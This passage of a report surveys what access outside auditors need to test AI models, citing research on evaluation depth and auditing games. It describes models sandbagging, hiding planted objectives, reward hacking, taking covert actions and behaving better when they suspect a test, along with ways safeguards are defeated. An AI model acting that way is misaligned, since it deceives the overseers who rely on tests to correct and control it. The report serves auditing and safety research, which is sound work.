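# Auditor access to AI models: what outside testers need, what the rules require, and why the rules seldom say

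## What an auditor of an AI model needs

An AI audit is a formal assessment of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, against a claim or a standard. It usually relies on one or more evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. For example, an evaluation might test whether a chatbot can write working attack code. An audit might examine the developer's claim that the chatbot gives hackers no useful help, and report whether the evidence supports it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) requires an audit both to verify the company's own safety claims and to measure its systems and practices against outside standards. Like most writing on the subject, the paper concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, whose risks are the least understood because the models are new.

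Small private organisations do much of the testing. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates frontier models and reviews the risk reports that developers write about them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risks. Governments also have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Auditing in the accountant's sense, where an outsider inspects records and procedures as well as the product, is newer to AI. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of it under public oversight, as they do for company accounts, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts.

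Developers mostly decide what any of these people may see. Companies usually share non-public material with outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the company began giving METR this access in October and also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. There is no agreed standard for settling such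 a complaint. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that September that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

### Kinds of access

The usual terms for auditor access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a fourth term, "outside-the-box".

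- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but cannot see inside it. An auditor might put several hundred virology questions to a model and grade the answers.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets a limited view of the internals, or a limited ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. With a view of the output probabilities, for instance, the auditor might notice that a correct answer came a close second to a refusal.
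- White-box access: the auditor has full use of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes between input and output) and its gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result), whether or not the auditor holds a copy. Suppose the worry is that a model panders to users' politics. The auditor can train a small classifier on the activations to check whether the model has registered the user's politics at all. If the classifier finds nothing, that is stronger evidence than a pile of harmless sample conversations.
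- Outside-the-box access: the auditor can use things other than the model, such as training data, documents, internal test results and staff. An auditor who has read the developer's own test results can aim new tests at whatever those left out.

Black-, grey- and white-box access give an auditor increasingly deep access to the model itself. Outside-the-box access is different because it covers information that an auditor couldn't learn even from the full set of weights, such as who approved the model's release.

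Authors define the categories of access differently, so two auditors who both report "grey-box access" may have had quite different permissions. Fine-tuning is the clearest example. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits it in two. The classification of the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, also varies, even within a single paper.

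| Kind of access | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box on the auditor's own data; white-box if the auditor also sets the training objective | Deeper than black-box; no colour given |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box in the glossary; beside black-box access in the table of assurance levels |
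| Chain of thought | No entry | Black-box | Grey-box in the glossary; beside black-box access in the table of assurance levels |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | A separate heading, "model information" | White-box in the glossary |

Definitions of "white-box" access also differ on whether the auditor must be able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues strictly reserve the term for auditors who can. If an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot take the weights away, they call the access "de facto white-box" and class it as a very light grey. The difference matters little for most audit purposes, since the same tests are possible either way, but it matters a good deal for security.

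### Where the question came from

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) was among the first systematic studies of how much access outsiders need. Developers had begun to keep their best models behind an application programming interface (API), through which a program sends prompts and receives answers. Bucknall and Trager avoided the labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" and sorted access by what a researcher does: sample from the model, fine-tune it, inspect its internals, modify them, or consult supporting material such as training data and earlier versions. They then coded 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers.

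The access researchers needed depended on the kind of research. Six of the 66 papers used only an API to access their models, and five of those six were evaluations. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, relied on an API alone. So basic sampling was enough for many evaluations in 2023, though the interviewees doubted that it would remain enough. They complained more about missing information. One author attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer had never used that method on the model.

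Casper and colleagues took a harder line a few months later. Every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had until then been black-box, and they feared that this would become the norm. Industry had pushed in that direction too. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues' central objection to black-box audits is that queries can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can prove, without further assumptions, that none does.

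*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. It says such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage now looks weaker because, according to Krywko, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models answer somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be, and are more cautious with staff of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who sees only outputs has little way to account for them.

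The two positions are compatible, since one sets a minimum level of access and the other holds that this minimum is too low for rigorous work. Neither specifies how much access a particular audit needs. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice. Researchers have since run experiments comparing depths of access and proposed graded levels.

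### Matching access to the claim

To work out what access an auditor needs, it helps to start with the claim the auditor has to confirm or reject. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds the whole exercise around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. An auditor can miss a danger, weakness or breach that exists (a false negative) or report one that doesn't (a false positive). The claim determines which mistake is the main risk and what access helps prevent it.

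If an auditor is testing the claim that a model cannot do something, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, a single success refutes it. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, the tester may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A failure points to inability only if the auditor has ruled out all of these.

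The auditor needs a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, with the filters switched off. The auditor also needs time and computing power, as well as access, for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Seeing the chain of thought helps the auditor tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training had only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. Without these things, the audit's likely error is to miss an ability the model has, and the developer may release the model because of that result.

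Tests can also produce false positives. If the test questions were in the training data, an auditor who cannot check the data may mistake a memorised answer for skill.

To test the claim that "the safeguards stop X", an auditor must have the product as customers will get it, with the same filters and standing instructions. An auditor who tests only a helpful-only model, without those safeguards, may report a false positive: a danger that the finished product blocks. Even a finding about the full product goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues note that relaxing a filter threshold or adding a rule for routing requests between models can materially change how easily people misuse the system.

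Testing the finished product only from the outside can miss real weaknesses. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, an auditor who tries 1,000 prompts at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing every one blocked (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). Attackers and good auditors don't choose prompts at random, but gradients direct their search far better. Casper and colleagues observe that gradient-based methods find attack prompts that look like gibberish to people and that a human tester would be very unlikely to find. They add that some of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks, which use a model's internals, on open ones. White-box access therefore helps an auditor even when the public will have only black-box access.

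The auditor also needs to test each layer separately. If a request fails, black-box access does not show whether the filter blocked it or the model refused. Even if every test result is correct, the auditor may credit a filter that contributed nothing, which is a false negative about the filter. The weakness then surfaces when somebody persuades the model to comply.

White-box access contributes almost nothing to checking the claim that **"the company follows its own safety policy."** Suppose the policy says that no model ships until a named committee has reviewed certain tests. The auditor needs the tests, the committee's decision records, and the log of any exceptions. The auditor also needs to interview the people involved, because documents record what should have happened more reliably than what did. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies,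 told Krywko, "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

Without such access, the usual error is again a false negative, a breach that nobody outside the company learns of. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and acknowledge that at the lowest, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between documentation and practice. At the next level, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal tests and compares decision records with the policy. Whatever the auditor did not sample remains unchecked, including models the company uses only in-house. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during in-house use, often long before any release.

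### Giving access and reporting it

Audits can reach the same verdict with very different access, so readers need to know what access the auditor had. Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and methods behind it, and that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny. The first conclusion corresponds to a duty to report access, meaning that the audit report must state what access and resources the auditor had. The second corresponds to a duty to give access, under which the developer must provide an auditor with access or resources.

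A rule can require a company to give an auditor access, or require the auditor to report what access it had, without requiring both. If the rule requires only reporting, an auditor who had a week with the public chatbot complies by saying so in the report. If it requires only access, a company could open everything to an auditor in confidence, and the public would see the auditor's conclusion with no way to judge how much weight to give it. In an example finding from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor who evaluated a system for three weeks through an API found no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. If the report left out the three weeks and the API, a limited statement about a test would become a broad claim about the system.

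Auditors have recently begun to negotiate for the right to report. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators working inside companies be transparent about the nature of their access, and that the companies actively help them do so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Rules limit what the team may see, but OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work.

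Neither duty guarantees that the public sees the evidence itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators had deep access and could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

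## Access to the model itself

An auditor's access to a model can range from the public chatbot to the model's activations and gradients. The table below lists the main kinds of access, roughly from shallowest to deepest. It mostly follows the list of access methods by Charnock and colleagues, who also group them into three proposed levels, AL1 to AL3. Developers don't have to grant access in this order. For example, an auditor might be able to fine-tune a model but not see its chain of thought.

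| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The safeguards that customers meet | What the model can do without those safeguards |
| Queries before release | The same, while the developer can still change its plans | Whether the filter or the model blocked a request |
| Filters switched off | The model's own refusals | Abilities behind the refusals |
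| A helpful-only version | What the model does when it doesn't refuse | Deliberate underperformance, and knowledge that training has suppressed |
| The raw chain of thought | Whether the model writes about holding back, or about being in a test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Output probabilities | How likely a given answer is, even if it never appears | Rare answers that the auditor didn't think to check |
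| Fine-tuning | Whether a missing ability comes back | Whether the model was hiding the ability or only needed practice |
| Activations and gradients | What the model registers but doesn't write, and how it behaves when the auditor alters its internal state | Everything outside the model, such as training data and company decisions |

### From the public product to the chain of thought

An auditor who has only the public product gets access too late to influence the release. Charnock and colleagues point out that commercial rate limits can also rule out statistically significant results. Query access before release solves the timing problem. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Developers can also offer checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in its training. An auditor who puts the same questions to each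 copy can see roughly when a behaviour appeared.

A chatbot normally lets people write only the user's side of the conversation, but query access can include more than that. Through a more permissive interface, the auditor can write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue, which researchers call prefilling. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) counts both techniques as black-box, because the auditor still only puts text in and gets text out. Both matter a great deal in the experiments below, so a finding that "black-box access was enough" may not apply to an auditor who has only the public chatbot.

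An auditor who can test a model with its filters off, use a helpful-only version and read the raw chain of thought still can't always explain why the model failed a task. The chain of thought doesn't include reasoning the model never writes out, and a model may underperform because of how it was trained, without reasoning about it at all.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 times, and an auditor who can only send queries wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, the probability that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The auditor needs that to be no more than 0.05:

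n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So it takes about 30,000 answers. For small p the result is close to 3/p, which means three million answers for a one-in-a-million behaviour. By the same calculation, an auditor who has collected 30,000 answers, all harmless, can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000, but not that it is zero. Measuring the rate takes more answers than catching a single case. For a standard error of 10 per cent of the rate, the auditor needs around 100 harmful answers, which at a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about a million answers in all.

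Real models do have rare failures of this kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1 per cent to 27 per cent.

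Output probabilities can replace all this sampling if the auditor can specify the answer in advance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The auditor feeds in the prompt and the answer together and reads off the probability of each token in the answer, then multiplies these to get the probability of the whole answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that this takes a single pass through the model. The interface must return probabilities for text the auditor supplies, not just for the model's own output. If the worry is that a model will reveal a particular password, one pass replaces 30,000 samples. It also distinguishes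 a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a billion, which sampling can't do at any practical scale. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n almost always contains no cases, whatever the exact rate.

The saving mostly disappears when the behaviour can be worded in many ways. "Any harmful answer" covers a vast number of texts, and the auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. The probability of one such text is only a lower limit on the total, and is often too low to be useful. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used the probability of one fixed sentence of dangerous instructions, or of a keyword within it, because these probabilities take little computation. They acknowledge that the fixed sentence may not reflect how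 likely the model is to give useful instructions in some other form.

Reasoning models have this problem even for one-word answers. The probability that a model will write "approve" depends on the chain of thought before it, so the auditor has to sample many chains and average the probabilities. If the reasoning usually settles the answer, the auditor needs almost as many samples with the probabilities as without them.

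An auditor with the weights has another option. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They first altered the activations of a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, which is called steering. They then sampled from the steered copy, had another model judge each answer, and corrected for the steering by weighting every harmful answer:

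estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [P_original(answer) / P_steered(answer)] × h(answer)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose half the steered copy's answers are harmful, and the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those. Each harmful answer then counts for 1/5,000, so the average over all answers is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

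With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with plain sampling. They leave a version that needs only prefilling and output probabilities to future work. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, but this check becomes noisy for the rarest behaviours. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is impractical for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method's estimates are therefore hardest to check for the rarest behaviours, where it would save the most samples.

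These calculations each assume a single prompt. The choice of prompt can matter more than the number of samples, and an auditor needs no special access to rephrase one. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. An auditor who drew 30,000 answers to the original would have had at most about a 3 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. With the rewording, 15 answers would have given a 95 per cent chance.

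Jones and colleagues combine the two approaches. They measure the probability of the bad behaviour for each of several hundred prompts, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to a much larger number of prompts. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Where it works, the auditor can learn from a test in which nothing went wrong, by distinguishing a prompt that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the bad behaviour, which is a warning, from one that had a 1 in a trillion chance.

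### Changing the model to see what it can do

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by further training, a process called unlearning. If the model then answers questions about the subject wrongly, an auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped using it, but fine-tuning the model can settle this.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks that changed only the prompt with six that altered the model's weights or activations. It tested them on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, produced with eight unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The best unlearning method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70 per cent to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. The strongest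 prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28 per cent, while the strongest attack that altered the model raised it to 66 per cent. An auditor limited to prompts would have had good reason to report that the knowledge was gone.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers also compared fine-tuning with a private prompt-based attack from the UK's AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

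The speed of the recovery suggests that fine-tuning uncovered knowledge the model already had, rather than teaching it the subject from scratch. No fine-tuning attack took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the training material was biology papers, however, so fine-tuning may also have taught the model some new things.

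For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, the result is better read as a cautious upper estimate of what someone might extract by a method not yet discovered. It can overstate what ordinary users could get. Che and colleagues present it in much this way, and note that all their models derive from the same original model.

Sandbagging is a harder test, because the model is underperforming on purpose. Researchers study it with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team, which doesn't know what was planted, tries to find it. In a game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, the model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the developers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

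That game had no innocent models, so a team could not lose by being too suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research nonprofit FAR.AI, included innocent models. Its red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits to mislead the investigators. A sandbagging model performed at full strength only if a secret password, or some other trigger, appeared in its input.

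In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try any prompts and examine activations, but it could not fine-tune the models or use gradients. It classified one model out of five correctly. It was more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. One of these was the small reference model that the team had for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing, and the team found it suspicious partly because it seemed weak for its size. The team was willing to see only one model deployed, Cedar, which was sandbagging. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural.

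The blue team had trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to recognise deception, and they gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But the probes also responded to double negatives, one of the harmless habits that the red team had planted, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the scores. The game is sometimes cited as a failure of black-box access, but the blue team also failed to use white-box evidence it already had.

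With permission to fine-tune and 80 more person-hours, the team improved its result to two out of five. It trained each model it tested on a single worked example of the task. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. The team also cleared one of the innocent models. However, it lost confidence in its one correct verdict from the first phase, on Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking exercises. The team ran out of time before it could fine-tune any model on those exercises. Later analysis showed that doing so would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

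Fine-tuning on the task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it was less reliable for identifying them. One innocent model also improved, by 10 points on a hard science test, and the team continued to suspect it. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its testers, because that requires knowing why its score was lower before fine-tuning. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous the model could be needs only the highest score.

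The method also has conditions that a real audit may not meet. The auditor must have a correct example of the task on which the model is underperforming, because training on other tasks did little to improve the performance of a model like Oak that sandbagged selectively. Taylor and colleagues also warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model withholds for its own reasons. The study had a single blue team and few models, so its scores are weak evidence of success rates in general.

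### The case for looking inside

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, bases its argument on this possibility. An auditor who sees only the answers can't tell whether good behaviour is usual for the model or a response to being tested. The chain of thought helps if the model writes there that it may be in a test, as several recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have done. Otherwise, the auditor has to look in the activations for signs that the model recognised the test.

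Apollo Research's best evidence that suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour comes from its work with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's reasoning partway through a task and measured how often it took covert actions, in which it secretly acted against its instructions or hid what it was doing. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks.

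Anthropic has found evidence that models can suspect they are being tested without writing it down. In tests of its Mythos Preview model, the chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 0.8 per cent of cases, but Anthropic found unwritten signs of it in 6.5 per cent by using tools that read the activations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

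Apollo Research concludes from this that evaluators should assume that every model is aware of every test and that this awareness materially affects any black-box result. It asks for access to the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Where a developer has a way to steer a model to treat a test as real use, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have it too.

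Not all of this requires white-box access. In the o3 experiment, testers needed permission to rewrite the model's reasoning, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow. But this is close to prefilling, and a developer could offer it without showing anyone the model's activations. Removing the remarks a little less than doubled the rate of covert actions, so the unedited test understated the problem but did not conceal it.

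The Mythos Preview figures are the strongest argument for access to activations, because they show that tools applied to the activations register something that the chain of thought omits. They don't show how often those tools are right, which matters because Taylor and colleagues' probes flagged double negatives as deception. Nor has anyone shown in these cases that an outside auditor with the same tools would have reached a different verdict on the model. The steering experiments come closer to showing this, because they changed what the model did.

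### When prompting does as well

Several experiments have compared black-box and white-box tools on the same task. In one, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets. One model hinted at a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one answered as though it knew the user's gender while denying it. A smaller model acted as the auditor and used various tools to guess each secret. Prefilling and having the model write the user's turn succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read activations also helped, but less. When the auditor asked for the secret word directly, nearly every tool failed to reveal it.

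Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the activations were less useful because a model may be able to refuse a question without retrieving the secret, which would leave little to find in the activations.

AuditBench is the largest comparison of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

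| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user's turn or raw text completion, used directly | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User's turn, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

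The helper model writes a large and varied set of prompts for the tool and returns all the results. Without the helper model, the agent used the same tools badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, in which the model continues a text outside any conversation, the agent never tried it. The gap between 35 and 58 per cent therefore came from better use of the same level of access.

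The white-box tools' results depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest group, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four points. Most of the black-box tools also failed on those models. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

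White-box tools helped the agent find some behaviours but not others. Some of the models were quietly biased against AI regulation. In the easiest group, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features), and in 14 with an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's activations in words). Two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent had a model with this behaviour write the user's messages, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

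The white-box tools often produced the right evidence, but the agent missed it. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty led them to confess to things they had not done, which sent the agent after false leads. Some of this may be because the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

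Better use of the tools has not always been enough, however. Anthropic gave AI predictors transcripts of a target model and let some of them also make five calls to one of three interpretability tools, applied to the model's activations. Anthropic chose tools that had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models, but predictors with a tool did no better than those with transcripts alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after manual and automated attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

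One reason for the difference may be that models with planted secrets are unusually easy to read. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two models on the secret material alone, and the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. The advantage went away when they mixed in ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own models. The white-box gains in these games may therefore be larger than an auditor would see on a frontier model.

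### Which claims the evidence covers

The experiments that favour black-box tools mostly concern discovery, where the auditor has to find out what strange habit or piece of knowledge a model has. Many varied prompts and permission to prefill seem to be more useful for this at present than access to activations. Automated investigation by conversation has also done fairly well in other work. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

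AuditBench can't measure how often its tools would flag a harmless model, because every model in it had a planted behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result supports only the claim that such an audit would catch a model that sabotages openly.

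None of this directly tests Apollo Research's worry. The AuditBench models had learned to deny their habits, but not to drop them when they noticed a test. A model that dropped its habits when it noticed a test would give a black-box investigator less to find, however good the prompts. Apollo Research's evidence therefore bears on a different claim, that a model will behave as well in use as it did in the test.

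Third, the evidence for deeper access is strongest for testing claims about a model's abilities, and it supports fine-tuning more than reading activations. Prompts failed to recover most of the knowledge that Che and colleagues recovered with a few steps of training, and they failed to expose Cedar. If a developer says its model can't do something dangerous, an auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can test that claim much more rigorously than one who can only prompt it.

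Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever a developer's own evaluation relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative is as good. This request doesn't depend on white-box tools being better in general. Suppose a developer reports that it suppressed its model's awareness of being tested and that the model still behaved well. An auditor who can only prompt the model can't repeat the experiment and has to take the developer's word for the result.

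## Information about the model and the company

Suppose a model answers questions about dangerous viruses badly. Fine-tuning it may show whether the knowledge is there, but not whether the developer tried to keep virology out of the training data, or whether the developer's own staff got a much higher score from the model last month. The auditor has to get that information from the developer's records and staff.

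### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer can disclose about a model into training data, deployment configuration, internal evaluation results and safety mitigations. For each kind, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. A developer most worried about leaks would choose minimal disclosure, while one that cares more about accurate results, or can control leaks, would choose comprehensive disclosure.

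The last column below shows what an auditor might conclude about the imaginary model that is bad at virology. "Dual-use" material can serve both harmless and harmful ends.

| Kind | Degree | What the developer discloses | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Minimal | Topics and sources left out; dual-use topics left in | The developer meant to exclude virology, so the model may really not know it |
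| | Substantial | How much dual-use material there is, by language, and how much got past the filters | Most of what got through is in Russian, so the tests should be too |
| | Comprehensive | Full composition, selection methods, and permission to search the data | The few correct answers were memorised from a published test |
| Deployment configuration | Minimal | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | The instructions forbid the subject, so bad answers say little about ability |
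| | Substantial | Non-public settings for tools, data connections and sampling | The test used the same settings that customers will get |
| | Comprehensive | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent | The model could do better with the developer's own agent software |
| Internal evaluation results | Minimal | Short statements, such as whether any internal result conflicts with the auditor's | No known result conflicts, if the statement is true |
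| | Substantial | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | The developer's finding of "no ability" comes from only 20 questions |
| | Comprehensive | Full reports and transcripts | The model scored badly because a tool kept crashing |
| Safety mitigations | Minimal | A list of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | No filter checks uploaded images |
| | Substantial | Design, thresholds and error rates of the filters | By the developer's own count, the filter misses one harmful request in 50 |
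| | Comprehensive | Direct use of the filters, and the examples used to train refusals | The filter misses more when requests are in a language absent from those examples |

A list of topics excluded from the training data describes only what the developer intended, since filters let some material through. Higher degrees of access let evaluators see what the model actually received. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given outside evaluators much more than the minimal degree of access.

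Auditors need to know the deployment configuration because the same weights can perform very differently inside different agent software. An auditor who doesn't know the configuration may test a system that no customer will use.

Full internal results can reveal that a developer's published results are a flattering selection. Charnock and colleagues mention developers that publish scores only with the safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. A safeguard's measured error rate also depends heavily on which requests the developer tried, and an auditor who can run the filter directly can try others.

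None of this information replaces access to the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, would be very hard to find by prompting, even for an auditor who had the entire training dataset.

### What a low deception score means

A model that deceives the user in only one of 200 test scenarios may be honest, but it may also have recognised the scenarios as tests or been trained on very similar ones. Apollo Research raised this kind of concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic itself decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail and other crimes, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025).

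So the auditor needs to know how well this particular model can tell a test from real use. Counting its remarks about being tested is a poor way to find out. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic printed these findings from the UK's AI Security Institute:

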